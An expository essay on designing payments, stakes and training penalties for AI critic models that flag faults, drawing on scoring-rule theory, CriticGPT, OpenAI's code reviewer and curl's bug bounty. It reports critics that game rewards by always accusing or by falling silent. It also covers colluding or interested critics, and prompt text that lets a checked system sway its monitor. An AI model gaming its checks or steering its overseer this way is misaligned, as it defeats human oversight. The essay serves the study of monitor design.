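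Many such bets together make up the Brier score. A bet that wins 1 − *t* if the fault is real and loses *t* if it isn't has a break-even probability of *t*. The critic is offered a continuous range of these bets, spread evenly over all values of *t*, and its report *r* commits it to every bet with a break-even probability between the base rate *b* and *r*. Its net winnings, doubled, are (1 − *b*)² − (1 − *r*)² if the fault is real and *b*² − *r*² if it isn't, which is exactly the payment over the base rate. With a base rate of 0.01, a critic that reports 0.60 has in effect accepted every bet with a break-even probability between 0.01 and 0.60.

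The statistician Mark Schervish proved in *A general method for comparing probability assessors* (1989) that, apart from some technical exceptions, every proper score for a yes-or-no event is a mixture of such thresholds, and the scores differ only in the weights. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. As Gneiting and Raftery note, the logarithmic score gives threshold *t* a weight of 1/(*t*(1 − *t*)), which grows without limit near 0 and 1 and explains the unlimited stake. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) checked the identity numerically by computing a forecast's shortfall from the bets and from the logarithmic score, and got 0.0891 bits per round each time.

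The designer's choice of score depends on which thresholds the platform might use. At $100 per point, the Brier payment gave the weak critic $129 a day for suspicions of 0.15, which are below the designer's threshold and would not lead to an investigation. If the designer expects its threshold to stay between 0.15 and 0.40, it can treat every report below 0.15 as 0.15 and every report above 0.40 as 0.40. The weak critic then earns nine cents a day and the better one about $200, and nobody can lose more than $13.75 on one report. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) proves that a score restricted in this way is still proper but no longer strictly proper. A critic that believes 0.02 loses nothing by reporting 0.14, so the designer should not rely on reports outside the range.

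### Critics that stake against each other

So far the platform has paid the critics. In a wagering mechanism, they pay one another. Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, set each forecaster's payment relative to the average payment of the others, so that better forecasters collect from worse ones. Lambert, Langford and colleagues (2008), in *Self-Financed Wagering Mechanisms for Forecasting*, extended the idea to wagers of different sizes. Each critic receives a score of 1 − (*r* − *y*)², and its profit is

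wager × (own score − average score, weighted by wagers)

Here three critics examine the same action:

| Critic | Report | Wager | Profit if the fault is real | Profit if it is not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | $20 | +$7.35 | −$3.55 |
| B | 0.10 | $10 | −$2.82 | +$1.73 |
| C | 0.01 | $10 | −$4.53 | +$1.82 |

Each profit column sums to zero, so the platform pays nothing. No critic can lose more than its wager. Lambert and colleagues also prove that a participant gains nothing by splitting its wager among several accounts, which is valuable when the participants are programs that can copy themselves.

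The mechanism's main drawback is that it does not pay critics for searching. If all three critics had examined the action carefully and reported 0.60, each would have earned zero, although the platform would have learned a great deal. Critics as a group can never earn back their computing costs from each other. Kilgour and Gerchak allow for an outside subsidy to each forecaster, and a platform that wants critics to keep searching would have to pay such a subsidy.

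All three critics in the table also expect to make money, but in a zero-sum game at least one of them must be mistaken. Lambert and colleagues assume that participants don't revise their beliefs when they see others betting against them. A sophisticated critic B would treat A's bet as evidence. Luo, Pennock and Wang (2026), in *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms*, point out that truthful reporting may stop being optimal once participants do revise their beliefs. They also note that the best wager is always either zero or the maximum allowed, so its size reveals little about how much the critic knows. Their replacement compares each model's score with a benchmark computed only from the other models, and subtracts a charge proportional to the square of the wager. A model that expects an advantage of *A* points then does best to wager *A*/2*k*, where *k* sets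 the size of the charge, so its wager reveals the advantage it expects. On question-answering and forecasting tests, this performed as well as methods that train a central system to weight the models. The operator may have to cover a deficit, up to a fixed limit.

Disagreement between critics also lets others make a guaranteed profit. If two critics wager $10 each and report 0.1 and 0.9, a third that has examined nothing can wager $10 on 0.5 and make $1.07 whatever the verdict. Chen, Devanur and colleagues, in *Removing Arbitrage from Wagering Mechanisms*, discovered this flaw and designed alternatives without it. Sealing the reports makes the flaw harder to exploit, but critics that share their reports with each other can still do so. Two critics that believe 0.1 and 0.9 can agree to both report 0.5, which gives them a higher combined score than honest reports would under either verdict,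 at the expense of everyone else in the pool.

Competition for rank causes a different problem. If the platform keeps only the top-scoring critic, the moderate score from an honest report may earn the critic nothing. *Probability elicitation, scoring rules, and competition among forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) shows that a forecaster who wants to beat another should typically exaggerate toward zero or one. A platform can avoid this by rewarding each critic according to its score instead of its rank. If there has to be a single winner, the platform can draw it by a lottery whose odds depend on the scores, as *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) proposes.

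### When only investigated cases count

The arithmetic so far assumes that the platform learns the truth about every action. In practice, the platform investigates the actions that critics flag and rarely learns the truth about the others.

*Eliciting Social Knowledge for Creditworthiness Assessment* (York, Dahleh and Parkes, 2021) describes this problem in small loans. A lender asks a borrower's neighbor for the probability of repayment, lends if the answer exceeds 0.6, and pays the neighbor according to how the answer scores against the result. If the lender refuses the loan, there is no result to score and the neighbor is paid nothing. A neighbor who believes the probability is 0.5 therefore earns nothing by reporting it, but can get the loan approved and expect a payment of 0.48 by reporting slightly more than 0.6.

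The payment over the base rate has the same flaw. If the platform investigates only reports above 0.21, any critic with a belief between 0.11 and 0.21 gains by rounding up to 0.21. The weak critic would report 0.21 on all 58 of its daily suspicions and expect about $103, and the platform would spend 19.5 hours investigating them.

York and colleagues' remedy is a score whose expected value is lowest at the decision threshold. For accusations, the simplest version replaces *b* with the investigation threshold *t*. It pays (*t* − *y*)² − (*r* − *y*)² for a report *r* above *t* and nothing for a report below it. An honest critic whose belief *p* is above *t* expects to earn (*p* − *t*)², while a critic whose belief is below *t* expects to lose money by reporting a probability above *t*.

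This protects the judge's time, but it biases the record. Violations make up 15% of the actions the platform investigates, compared with 1% of all actions. The one violation the critic misses each day never enters the record, so the critic's recall looks perfect, and nobody can tell whether the probability is right when it reports 0.001.

If some cases go unscored, a critic can also misreport to influence which of its predictions are scored. In an example from *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014), a company will invest in either solar or wind power, and an expert has new information only about solar. An honest report would lead the company to choose wind, and the expert would score nothing. So the expert claims that wind is hopeless, the company chooses solar, and the expert expects to score 2/9 of a point for what it knows. A critic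 could do the same when the platform has time to investigate only one of two suspicious actions. Chen and colleagues prove that honesty is always the expert's single best strategy only if the decision maker takes every available action with some probability above zero.

A platform can do this by randomly auditing actions that no critic flagged. If it audits each one with probability *q* and divides the payment by *q*, the critic's expected payment is the same as if the platform had checked every action. The platform can audit doubtful actions more often, as long as *q* is above zero for every action and each payment is divided by that action's *q*. *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions* (2024) uses this kind of weighting in a wagering mechanism.

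Audits take time and expose critics to large losses. On the example platform, auditing 2% of the unflagged actions means checking about 19 a day, which takes a little over six hours and finds a missed violation about once every 50 days. The platform multiplies each payment by 50, so a critic that reported a probability of 0.001 on a real violation loses about $90 instead of $1.79. At an audit rate of 0.1%, the platform checks one action a day and the critic loses $1,790 for the same miss, which few critics could cover. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) notes the same trade-off for decision makers, who face highly variable payments and large worst-case losses when they select some actions very rarely. I would start with a few percent and accept the working hours, because the audits are also the only unbiased source for the base rate.

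### A critic with an interest in the outcome

In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2011) imagines a mayor who will move a ceremony indoors if the chance of rain is high enough, and a weather forecaster whose relative owns the banquet hall. The forecaster gains by overstating the chance of rain, and an ordinary scoring rule may not prevent the exaggeration.

The Brier score is a weak deterrent here because it penalizes small exaggerations only slightly. Suppose the platform scores everything at $100 per point, and a critic gains *D* whenever its report exceeds 0.21 and triggers an investigation. Exaggerating from *p* to just above 0.21 costs the critic about 100(0.21 − *p*)² on average. If *D* is only $4, every critic with a belief above 0.01 gains by exaggerating. Even at $1,000 per point, exaggerating is still profitable for beliefs above 0.15.

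The plain $50 reward and $13 stake do about as well as that larger score. Their single threshold is the decision threshold, so exaggeration costs the critic $63 times the distance between its belief and that threshold, and a critic with a $4 interest is tempted to exaggerate only if its belief is above 0.14. A designer who worries mostly about interested critics should therefore concentrate the score's weight around the decision threshold. Boutilier similarly concludes that, to limit misreporting, the score needs to curve sharply only near the points where the decision changes.

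His main remedy is a compensation rule, which offsets the expert's interest, leaving only the score. In the example, the platform would charge the critic $4 for every report above 0.21. This works if the platform knows the interest, but a rival that wants the accused suspended has good reason to hide how much the suspension is worth to it. If the platform guesses $3 instead of $4, the remaining $1 still makes exaggeration profitable for beliefs above 0.11 at the $100 scale.

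A critic may also influence the verdict. If the judge reads "95% certain" at the top of an accusation and finds it persuasive, the critic has partly written the answer that decides its own payment. Della Penna (2026), in *Beyond Self-Resolution*, proves that honest advice survives if

*γ* > *D* + 2*Lε*

Here *γ* is what the critic loses by misreporting when it can't influence the verdict, *D* is its interest in the decision, *L* is how strongly its payment depends on the verdict, and *ε* is how far its report can shift the verdict. Larger payments raise *γ* and can outweigh *D*, but they raise *L* in the same proportion, so they can't make up for a judge that the critic can sway. The platform has to reduce *ε* directly, by hiding the critic's stated confidence from the judge or by sending a random share of cases to a judge that hasn't seen the accusation. Della Penna shows that the critic's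 influence falls in proportion to that share.

### Mistaken verdicts and slow evidence

Because the platform scores against the judge's verdict, the critic does best by predicting that verdict, including the judge's mistakes. With the judge that upholds 90% of true accusations and 10% of false ones, a critic that is 60% sure of a fault should report 0.58, and one that is certain of innocence should report 0.10. A designer who knows the error rates can recover the critic's belief from its report by subtracting 0.1 and dividing by 0.8. *Randomized Wagering Mechanisms* (2018) instead corrects the score for errors in the recorded outcome. The benchmark, *b*, must also be adjusted for the judge's errors. If this judge ruled on all 1,000 actions and the designer left *b* at 0.01, a critic that had examined nothing could report 0.108 every time and collect about $960 a day.

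Even with accurate verdicts, it takes a long time to identify a bad critic. A critic that reports 0.9 when its evidence justifies 0.6 loses an average of 0.09 points per report compared with an honest critic, but it scores better than the honest critic on 60% of reports. It takes about 43 judged reports before the average loss is twice the size of the random variation in that average. Low probabilities take far more reports to check. The platform needs roughly 10,000 audits to tell whether the actions a critic rates at 0.001 are really faulty at twice that rate. If they are, it would expect to find 20 faults instead of 10. At 19 audits a day, that takes almost a year and a half, and the operator will probably have replaced the critic by then.

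## Training critics with penalties for false alarms

When a critic forfeits a deposit, its operator loses the money. The model owns nothing, so a penalty can act on the model itself only through training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the better-scoring attempts more likely. The score can include a stake. For example, an upheld accusation could add 1 point, a rejected one could subtract 0.26, and silence could leave the score unchanged. These values keep the ratio of the $50 reward to the $13 stake, so the break-even probability is still about 0.21. The critic needs no information about the penalty, because training makes whatever led to it less common.

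Training reinforces any policy that raises the average score, including never accusing and always accusing, neither of which requires the critic to examine anything.

### When the critic stops accusing

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, study models that gain a point for a right answer, lose a set penalty for a wrong one and score zero for abstaining. A critic that may accuse or stay silent faces the same choice. In their analysis, if the critic accuses with probability *a*, training pushes on this choice with a strength proportional to *a*(1 − *a*), which is 0.25 when it accuses half the time and about 0.001 when it accuses once in a thousand. To prevent extremes, engineers usually add a term that pulls the model back toward its original behavior, but that pull shrinks by the same factor. A critic that has nearly stopped accusing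 therefore gets almost no push to start again, even on items where it would be right.

The collapse can happen only if accusing every action loses points on average. With the scores above, and 1% of actions being violations, a critic that did this would lose about a quarter of a point per action. The critic's decisions must also rely partly on the same internal computation, so that losing points for accusations based on weak suspicions also discourages accusations based on strong ones. That seems likely in a neural network, although Che and colleagues prove their result only for simplified models.

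A critic's average reward can rise even as it stops making accusations. The weaker critic from the running example loses about $200 a day, so falling silent would raise its reward by $200 but eliminate its nine daily catches. An engineer who watches only the average reward would see steady improvement, so the number of accusations needs its own chart. Within ten training steps of Che and colleagues' live test, a model with 1.5 billion parameters stopped answering questions that it could still solve.

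A common training method also changes the penalty. It compares a group of attempts at the same item and divides their scores by the spread within the group. If only one attempt in the group makes an accusation, this division makes a reward of +1 and a penalty of −0.26 equal in size. The threshold for accusing then rises from 0.21 to 0.5, and it would be 0.5 for any penalty the designer chose.

Moderate penalties can still work. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, on logic puzzles with six penalties for a wrong answer, from 0 to 20 points. Without a penalty, the model never abstained and got about 15% of the puzzles wrong. With penalties of 1, 2 or 5 points, wrong answers fell below 2%, and the model abstained far more on hard puzzles than on easy ones. At 10 points, it was abstaining on 97% of the easy puzzles by step 80 of training,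 but it had recovered by step 300, when it abstained on only 10% of them. At 20 points, it abstained on everything.

In the same team's results on competition mathematics with the larger Qwen3.5-4B, a penalty of 1 point cut the share of problems that the model got wrong from 11.4% to 6.25%. The model still solved 87.6% of all the problems, about one point fewer than without a penalty. A penalty of 10 cut the share it got wrong to 2.75%. Nearly 96% of the answers it gave were then correct, but it abstained on 34% of the problems and so solved only about 63% of them. Raising the penalty from 1 to 10 therefore removed fewer errors than the first point had, and lost far more correct answers. Critics do a different task, so the exact figures won't carry over to them, but a designer should probably try a small penalty first.

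### When the critic accuses everything

Many critics have to give a verdict on every item, so not objecting counts as judging the item acceptable. *SWE-Critix* (2026) trains a checker of coding agents in this way, with +1 for a correct verdict in either direction and −1 for an incorrect one. The break-even probability is 50%, which is reasonable, but if most of the training examples are faulty, or most are sound, a critic can score well by giving the same verdict every time. A critic that rejects every example averages 0.70 points if 85% of them are faulty, and one that passes every example averages 0.98 if 1% are faulty.

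In *Beyond the Verdict*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) report a trial run in which a critic apparently learned to guess "faulty". The critic judges programs written for programming contests, and 85% of its 20,000 training programs were faulty. The run rewarded only the correct verdict, and the reward climbed while accuracy on separate test programs stayed between 56% and 58%. Over the run, the critic's average use of its testing tools fell from 4.9 times per program to less than once.

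Under the revised scoring, a critic that rejects a program earns most of its points by proving that the program fails. A correct rejection alone earns 0.05 points. The critic can also submit code that generates a test input. It earns another 0.05 if the code runs, 0.10 more if the input is legal under the problem's rules, 0.75 more if the input makes the program fail, and a final 0.05 for naming the right type of failure. Correctly passing a good program earns the full point. Rejecting everything without evidence now averages about 0.04 points instead of 0.85.

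This scheme has no explicit penalty for a false alarm, but a critic that rejects a good program gives up the point it would have earned by passing it, which is a substantial stake. A critic that cannot find a failing input must be roughly 80% sure of a fault before rejecting is worthwhile, while one that can reliably prove any real fault needs to be only about 50% sure. The effective stake is therefore lower for critics that can support their accusations, which is sensible for any staking scheme.

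Training raised the share of faulty programs for which the critic found a working counterexample from 41% to 63%, and raised the critic's average accuracy on a new set of contest programs from 71% to 87%. Three competitive programmers checked 400 of its written diagnoses and judged 83% of them correct. Of the 65 incorrect ones, 37 alleged a bug in a program that had full marks and gave no working counterexample. Among diagnoses that came with a counterexample, the counterexample worked for 72% of the correct ones and 10% of the rest, so whether it worked was a good indicator of whether the diagnosis was correct.

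Deng and colleagues then tested an additional penalty of 0.5 points for passing a faulty program. On the 630 harder test programs, their percentages work out to these counts:

| | No extra penalty | Penalty of 0.5 for a missed fault |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty programs passed, of 420 | 46 | 31 |
| Good programs accused, of 210 | 49 | 78 |

The table shows that the penalty prevented 15 missed faults, raising recall from 89% to 93%, but caused 29 more false alarms. The researchers left it out of their final critic, but a platform where a missed fault does more than twice the damage of a false alarm would have done better to keep it.

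Because two thirds of these programs were faulty, 88% of the accusations were right without the extra penalty. With the same error rates and a base rate of 1%, about 4% would be. (The hard test set includes many programs that are nearly correct, so ordinary work should produce fewer mistakes. When the final critic reviewed successive drafts from two other models, it wrongly accused about 3% of the good programs.)

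Changing the rewards for correct verdicts has a similar effect. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) gives a critic 0.8 points for correctly faulting an answer and 0.6 for correctly passing one, which lowers the break-even probability that an answer is wrong from 50% to 43%. The critic then passed a smaller share of the good answers, but the answers it passed were more often good. Favoring correct passes instead reversed both effects. Modest changes to the score can therefore make a trained critic stricter or more lenient, but they again reduce one kind of error by increasing the other.

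### CriticGPT and human ratings

A computer can test a contest program against an input, but it usually can't determine whether an agent exceeded its instructions or whether a design is insecure. OpenAI's CriticGPT, described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), is an early example of a critic trained on human judgment instead. Contractors planted subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written and described each one as if they had found it in a review. They also had to check that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. Other versions of the critic then reviewed the code, and the contractors rated each review from 1 to 7 on several questions, including whether it found the planted bug, missed anything serious, contained a nitpick or invented a problem.

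Training used only the overall rating. A second model learned to predict that rating, and the critic learned to score well with the second model. Contractors had instructions to favor accurate reviews without nitpicks, so invented bugs carried a penalty, but its size depended on how much the contractors happened to deduct. Nobody could look up that amount or set it to match the effort an investigation takes.

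The planted bugs gave the contractors something definite to check. Without them, raters agreed less about which review was better, and the resulting critics did much worse. However, nearly all the training code contained a fault, and such a mix can reward constant accusation. Reinforcement learning nevertheless made CriticGPT more conservative. It raised the critic's precision but lowered its recall, and on naturally occurring bugs CriticGPT was sometimes less thorough than ordinary ChatGPT.

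To recover thoroughness, McAleese and colleagues added a search when the critic was in use. The program makes the critic quote a passage of code and comment on it, generates four continuations, keeps the best two and repeats this for four rounds. From the resulting 28 reviews it selects the one with the highest total of

predicted rating + bonus × number of quoted passages

A larger bonus selects longer reviews, which catch more real bugs but also contain more invented ones. The four settings tested produced averages of two, three, four and five comments. An extra comment stays in the review only if it lowers the predicted rating by less than the bonus, so the bonus works like a threshold. Operators can change it without retraining the critic.

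Contractors preferred CriticGPT's reviews to human ones in 63% of comparisons on naturally occurring bugs. The critic also reviewed answers that one human rater had called flawless. When it alleged a problem, a second rater who saw the allegation agreed in 24% of cases that the answer was substantially worse than its rating. Second raters who saw no allegation marked down only 6% of such answers. The critic may have produced part of this gap by persuading people, but it probably also found many real faults.

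CriticGPT still invented problems far more often than human reviewers did. People who edited its reviews removed some of the invented problems, and these teams of a person and CriticGPT raised fewer false alarms than CriticGPT alone while finding a similar number of bugs. McAleese and colleagues didn't know which balance between missed and invented bugs would be best for training other models, and they thought the experiment to find out would be too expensive.

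### One critic for training, another for people

By December 2025, OpenAI had chosen different balances for different uses. Trębacz and colleagues describe a code reviewer, a separate system from the one that approves Codex's actions outside the sandbox. It reads a proposed code change, searches the rest of the project, runs code and posts comments for the author. Its stated objective is to maximize

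*P*(correct) × *C*(saved) − *C*(human verification) − *P*(incorrect) × *C*(false alarm)

The three terms correspond to those in the designer's threshold: the value of a catch, the investigation cost and the harm of a false alarm. Some correct comments have negative value, such as one about a typo in a personal research notebook.

The team accepted somewhat lower recall in exchange for higher precision, because developers ignore or switch off a reviewer that wastes their time, and it then catches nothing. They call their chosen balance "an opinionated guess" and let users adjust it with instructions, which range from reporting only the most certain, critical problems to sharing as many findings as possible.

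The reviewer comments on 36% of the changes that Codex writes entirely by itself. Authors change the code in response to 46% of those comments, compared with 53% of comments on human-written changes. These figures only approximate precision, because authors may ignore a correct comment about something minor or make a harmless change in response to a wrong one. Even if every ignored comment were a false alarm, about half of the comments would still be useful, well above the 21% at which accusations become worthwhile in the running example.

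Trębacz and colleagues also use the comparison to check whether the model is learning to write faults that it doesn't notice, which might happen because Codex and its reviewer are the same underlying model. They take the similar response rates as a sign that it isn't. This is weak evidence, because the rates cover only the comments the reviewer made, not the faults it didn't mention. Another of their results is less reassuring. When they reduced the reviewer's computing budget, its ability to find known bugs fell faster on AI-written code than on human-written code.

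OpenAI wants the opposite balance in the checks that score Codex during training, and accepts false alarms to catch as many mistakes as possible. Nobody has to read those accusations. A false alarm only withholds reward from one good attempt among many, while a missed fault rewards a bad attempt and makes similar ones more likely. The training checks can also use extra information about the task, so they depend less on guesses about what the developer intended.

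*OS-Themis* (2026), a paper on critics for agents that operate computer screens, sets out the arithmetic behind this preference. Suppose an agent succeeds in 10% of its attempts, and the critic passes 90% of the successes and 10% of the failures. Half of the rewarded attempts are then failures. If a stricter critic passes 80% of the successes and only 5% of the failures, 64% of the rewarded attempts are successes. A critic can be too strict, however, since an agent that almost never earns a reward has little to learn from. Trębacz and colleagues add that a coding model may learn to pass an over-sensitive checker by writing cautious or stylized code that annoys users.

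A critic trained for one of these jobs is therefore a poor choice for the other. If someone uses a checker built for training to accuse agents in public, it will raise many false alarms, and its operator will lose staked money because of behavior that the checker's makers chose.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

A critic that always reports a probability can't fall silent in the same way. Che and colleagues recommend training the model to answer every question and state its confidence, with a Brier penalty for inaccurate confidence and a separate reward for correct answers. The operator applies a threshold only when the model is in use. In their analysis, if the model reports nearly zero when the true chance is 30%, training still pushes the report strongly upward, because the penalty applies to every report. In their experiments, this training increased the share of questions answered,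 accuracy and calibration together.

Mehul Damani and colleagues proposed such a Brier-score reward in 2025. With *y* equal to 1 for a correct claim and 0 for a wrong one, and *r* the reported confidence, the score is

*y* − (*r* − *y*)²

Without the first *y*, a critic could make a false accusation, report zero confidence in it and lose nothing. With it, a critic that honestly reports its chance *p* of being right expects to score *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), which is *p*², so it does best to look for claims that are likely to be true. A critic that can choose what to allege will therefore score higher with a trivial complaint that is certainly correct (1 point) than with a serious security hole that it has a 60% chance of being right about (0.36 points on average). A designer who uses this reward for open-ended reviews has to weight it by severity, or the critic will learn to nitpick.

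Confidence training can also lead a model to report the same confidence for nearly every answer. Moon trained a 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo 3, to report corrected estimates of its chance of being right, using example reports rather than a Brier reward. In two of three runs, the trained model stated 29% for about 99% of its answers. This was less misleading than its original near-certainty, but it was no help in deciding which answers to trust. The same training worked much better on Qwen2.5-7B, where answering only when the stated confidence passed a threshold scored better than never answering. A critic on a platform with very few violations might similarly learn to report 1% for everything, so designers should check that its reports vary and that the higher ones correspond to real faults.

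Penalizing errors directly can give better results than confidence training if the penalty stays fixed. Mohamadi and colleagues compared their penalty-trained models with a confidence-trained model like Damani's. The penalty-trained models scored higher when errors were penalized, especially at high penalties, and did equally well when they weren't. Confidence training is still more practical when investigation costs or stakes change, because an operator can move the confidence threshold without training another critic.

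### Stating the penalty in the prompt

A platform might hope to avoid all this training by announcing the stake to an existing model. The test instructions proposed in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* do this with a confidence target *t* and a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer, against a gain of 1 for a right one. (For a target of 0.75 the paper lists 2 points, but its formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 belongs with a target of two thirds.)

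Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the journal version of that work, ran the test of four frontier models that Moon mentions, using 4,326 factual questions. With a penalty of 1 point, the models' average scores were:

| Model | Penalty not stated | Penalty stated | Stated, with consistency check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
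| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

Stating the penalty helped every model. Scores improved further in the last column, where each model answered twice, compared its two answers and abstained if they disagreed. Without this check, the same models scored worse at the higher targets than if they had never answered, even when told the penalty. An operator could apply the check to a critic by running it twice and making the accusation only if both runs find the same fault.

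Other tests found almost no response to penalties. Mohamadi and colleagues gave 11 frontier models questions in school mathematics, medicine and graduate-level science, allowed them to abstain and told them that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer. The models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong, whatever the penalty. With a 100-point penalty, a model that is wrong one time in ten loses about nine points per question on average, when it could have scored zero by always abstaining. Models trained to reason at length, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, did no better than the others. The results may differ from those of Kalai and colleagues because of the questions, since models may be better at detecting that they can't recall an obscure date than at detecting a mistake in a calculation. Newer models may also respond better to penalties.

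The wording of a prompt can matter more than the size of the penalty. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a prompt that worked for GPT-4o had little effect on Gemma 3 27B, which abstained less than 5% of the time until the required confidence reached 80%. The researchers generated 20 paraphrases and chose the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. With that prompt, the model abstained more as the threshold rose, but ordinary wording might not have had this effect.

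Moon's small models showed the same sensitivity to wording. With the required confidence held at 75%, they abstained 35% of the time under one paraphrase of the rule and 10% under another. They abstained 55% of the time when told to say "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer, with no threshold or penalty. OpenAI's code reviewer also responds to plain instructions about how selective to be. Telling a critic plainly that it can stay silent may make it more careful than telling it the size of its deposit.

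Plain instructions can't reproduce an exact break-even probability, however, and training a model to obey stated numbers has only partly worked. Mohamadi and colleagues trained one model on mathematics with penalties that varied from question to question and appeared in the prompt. Raising the stated penalty from 0 to 10 changed its abstention rate by 8 percentage points, while the rates of models trained separately for those two penalties differed by 34 points. Moon trained OLMo 3 on targets of 50% and 90%. The model answered 31% of questions at the 50% target but only 17% at an untrained target of 30%, when it should have answered more. A later version trained on four targets did answer less as the target rose, but it didn't follow its training rule closely at targets it hadn't seen.

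These results are another reason to keep the threshold in a program outside the model if the stakes change often. A platform that uses only a few levels can train a separate critic for each. In Mohamadi and colleagues' logic puzzles, the model trained without a penalty scored 0.84 when errors weren't penalized and −2.36 when each error deducted 20 points. With the same 20-point deduction, the model trained with a 10-point penalty scored 0.56. Separate critics also give the judge a rough measure of confidence. The model trained with a 10-point penalty was right more than 99% of the time when it answered, compared with 95% for the one trained with a 1-point penalty, so a judge could review the stricter critic's accusations first.

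An irrelevant sentence could also remove the caution of Moon's trained models. At a 75% target, the first version answered 1% of the questions, but it answered more than 93% when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words." before each one. The version trained on four targets was just as easily disrupted. A critic has to read text written by the system it is checking, so that system might be able to influence when the critic makes accusations by including similar sentences. An operator should therefore test the critic with such sentences in the material under review before putting a deposit behind it.

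## Charging deposits and fees for reports

A project that receives accusations from strangers' AI tools can't retrain those tools, so it can only change what a report earns or costs the sender. Software security has the most experience with this, because many companies and open-source projects run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. Each report is an accusation against a piece of code, and the project's maintainers judge it. Senders used to lose hours of work when a report was rejected, but AI tools have reduced that to minutes.

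### What happened at curl

curl is a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, in *The pressure*, puts the number of installations at perhaps thirty billion. The project started its bounty in April 2019 on HackerOne, a platform that handles such reports for many organizations, and over the years it brought in 87 confirmed vulnerabilities for a little over $100,000. Rewards ran from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one. In a talk covered by Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, Stenberg blamed the top prize for the habit of labeling every report critical.

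For years, a little over 15% of the reports sent to curl described real vulnerabilities. In 2025 the share fell below 5%, so the maintainers rejected at least 19 reports for each one they confirmed, up from fewer than six. Some of the false reports were convincing. One from May 2025 included a fake log of a debugging session, and the supposedly faulty function did not exist in curl.

Stenberg first tried remedies that didn't change the bounty. He added a question about AI use to the form, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting to it. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Public ridicule helped a little. On January 31, 2026, curl ended the bounty and moved its reporting to GitHub, the site that hosts its code.

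The move to GitHub was a mistake for reasons unrelated to rewards. For example, GitHub sent the full text of confidential reports by email, and the team couldn't publish the reports it rejected. Reporting returned to HackerOne on March 1, still without a bounty. By then the flood had "dried out substantially", Stenberg wrote, although early in February he had suspected that ending the bounty might not make much difference. But by May the project was receiving more than one report a day, double the rate of 2025, and the quality of reports was far higher than ever before. daily.dev's *High-Quality Chaos*, a summary of another of Stenberg's posts, gives a confirmed rate of about 15% to 16%, with signs of AI in nearly every report.

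Better reports still meant more work. For every 100 reports that arrived in 2025, about 95 failed. In the same span of 2026, 200 arrived for every 100 the year before, and at the new rate about 31 of them were real and 169 failed. Stenberg (2026) estimates in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that about 43% of the year's reports described ordinary bugs, so many of the failures were useful. But each of the 31 real reports needed a patch and a public advisory. A refundable deposit would not have reduced that work, because people with correct reports get their money back. The project eventually refused all reports for the month of July. Since October 26 it has asked reporters to post less serious vulnerabilities in public, so that outsiders can help to judge them (Stenberg, *Scrutinize our assessments*).

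The better reports may not be due to the end of the bounty, because curl also changed platforms twice in those months and AI models improved. Stenberg polled other maintainers and heard of the same trend at dozens of projects, including the Linux kernel, Firefox and Django, which suggests that better models were the cause. The bounty also doesn't explain the original flood well. HackerOne told Stenberg that report volumes at Ruby, Node and Rails, which also paid for reports, had stayed flat or fallen slightly while curl's rose. At his talk, an audience member described a 600% increase at a project that had never paid anything.

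The Apache Software Foundation offers a cleaner comparison. It pays no bounties itself, but an outside platform, huntr.com, paid for flaws found in some Apache projects, so Apache received paid and unpaid reports at the same time. According to the foundation's *huntr.com discontinued*, most reports through its own channel now involve AI too, but those from huntr.com seemed especially sloppy, and it stopped accepting them. Reporters in both channels had access to the same models, so payment probably contributed to the sloppiness. But the two channels may also attract different people, and Apache published no figures.

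### Deposits and fees compared

Bram Cohen, who created the file-sharing system BitTorrent, proposes in *Bug Bounty Submissions Should Require Deposits* that everyone who submits a report put down a deposit of around $100. His company has spent a lot of engineering time on bad reports. He argues that people working by hand rarely submitted a report with a 1% chance of being right, because thinking up the attack took more work than checking it. With AI, producing such a report takes nearly no work.

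A 1% chance of a $5,000 bounty is worth $50. If the project keeps the $100 deposit whenever it rejects a report, the sender also expects to lose $99, so the report isn't worth sending. With a $10,000 bounty, the chance is worth $100, and sending the report has an expected profit of $1. In general, with a deposit *S* and a bounty *R*, the sender breaks even when the probability that the project accepts the report is *S*/(*R* + *S*).

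A reporter loses a nonrefundable fee *F* whether the report is right or wrong, so reporting is profitable when *pR* > *F*, or *p* > *F*/*R*. This threshold is almost the same as the one for an equal deposit unless the bounty is small. The table uses the four bounties that GitHub (2026) set for its public program in July, although GitHub charges neither a deposit nor a fee.

| Bounty | Break-even with a $100 deposit | Break-even with a $100 fee |
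|---|---|---|
| $250 | 28.6% | 40% |
| $2,000 | 4.8% | 5% |
| $5,000 | 1.96% | 2% |
| $10,000 | 0.99% | 1% |

Someone who is 90% sure of a flaw, though, loses $100 under the fee and expects to lose only $10 under the deposit. Over 50 such reports, that is $5,000 compared with an expected $500. The fee therefore takes ten times as much from the people a project most wants to hear from, but deters long shots only slightly more than the deposit does.

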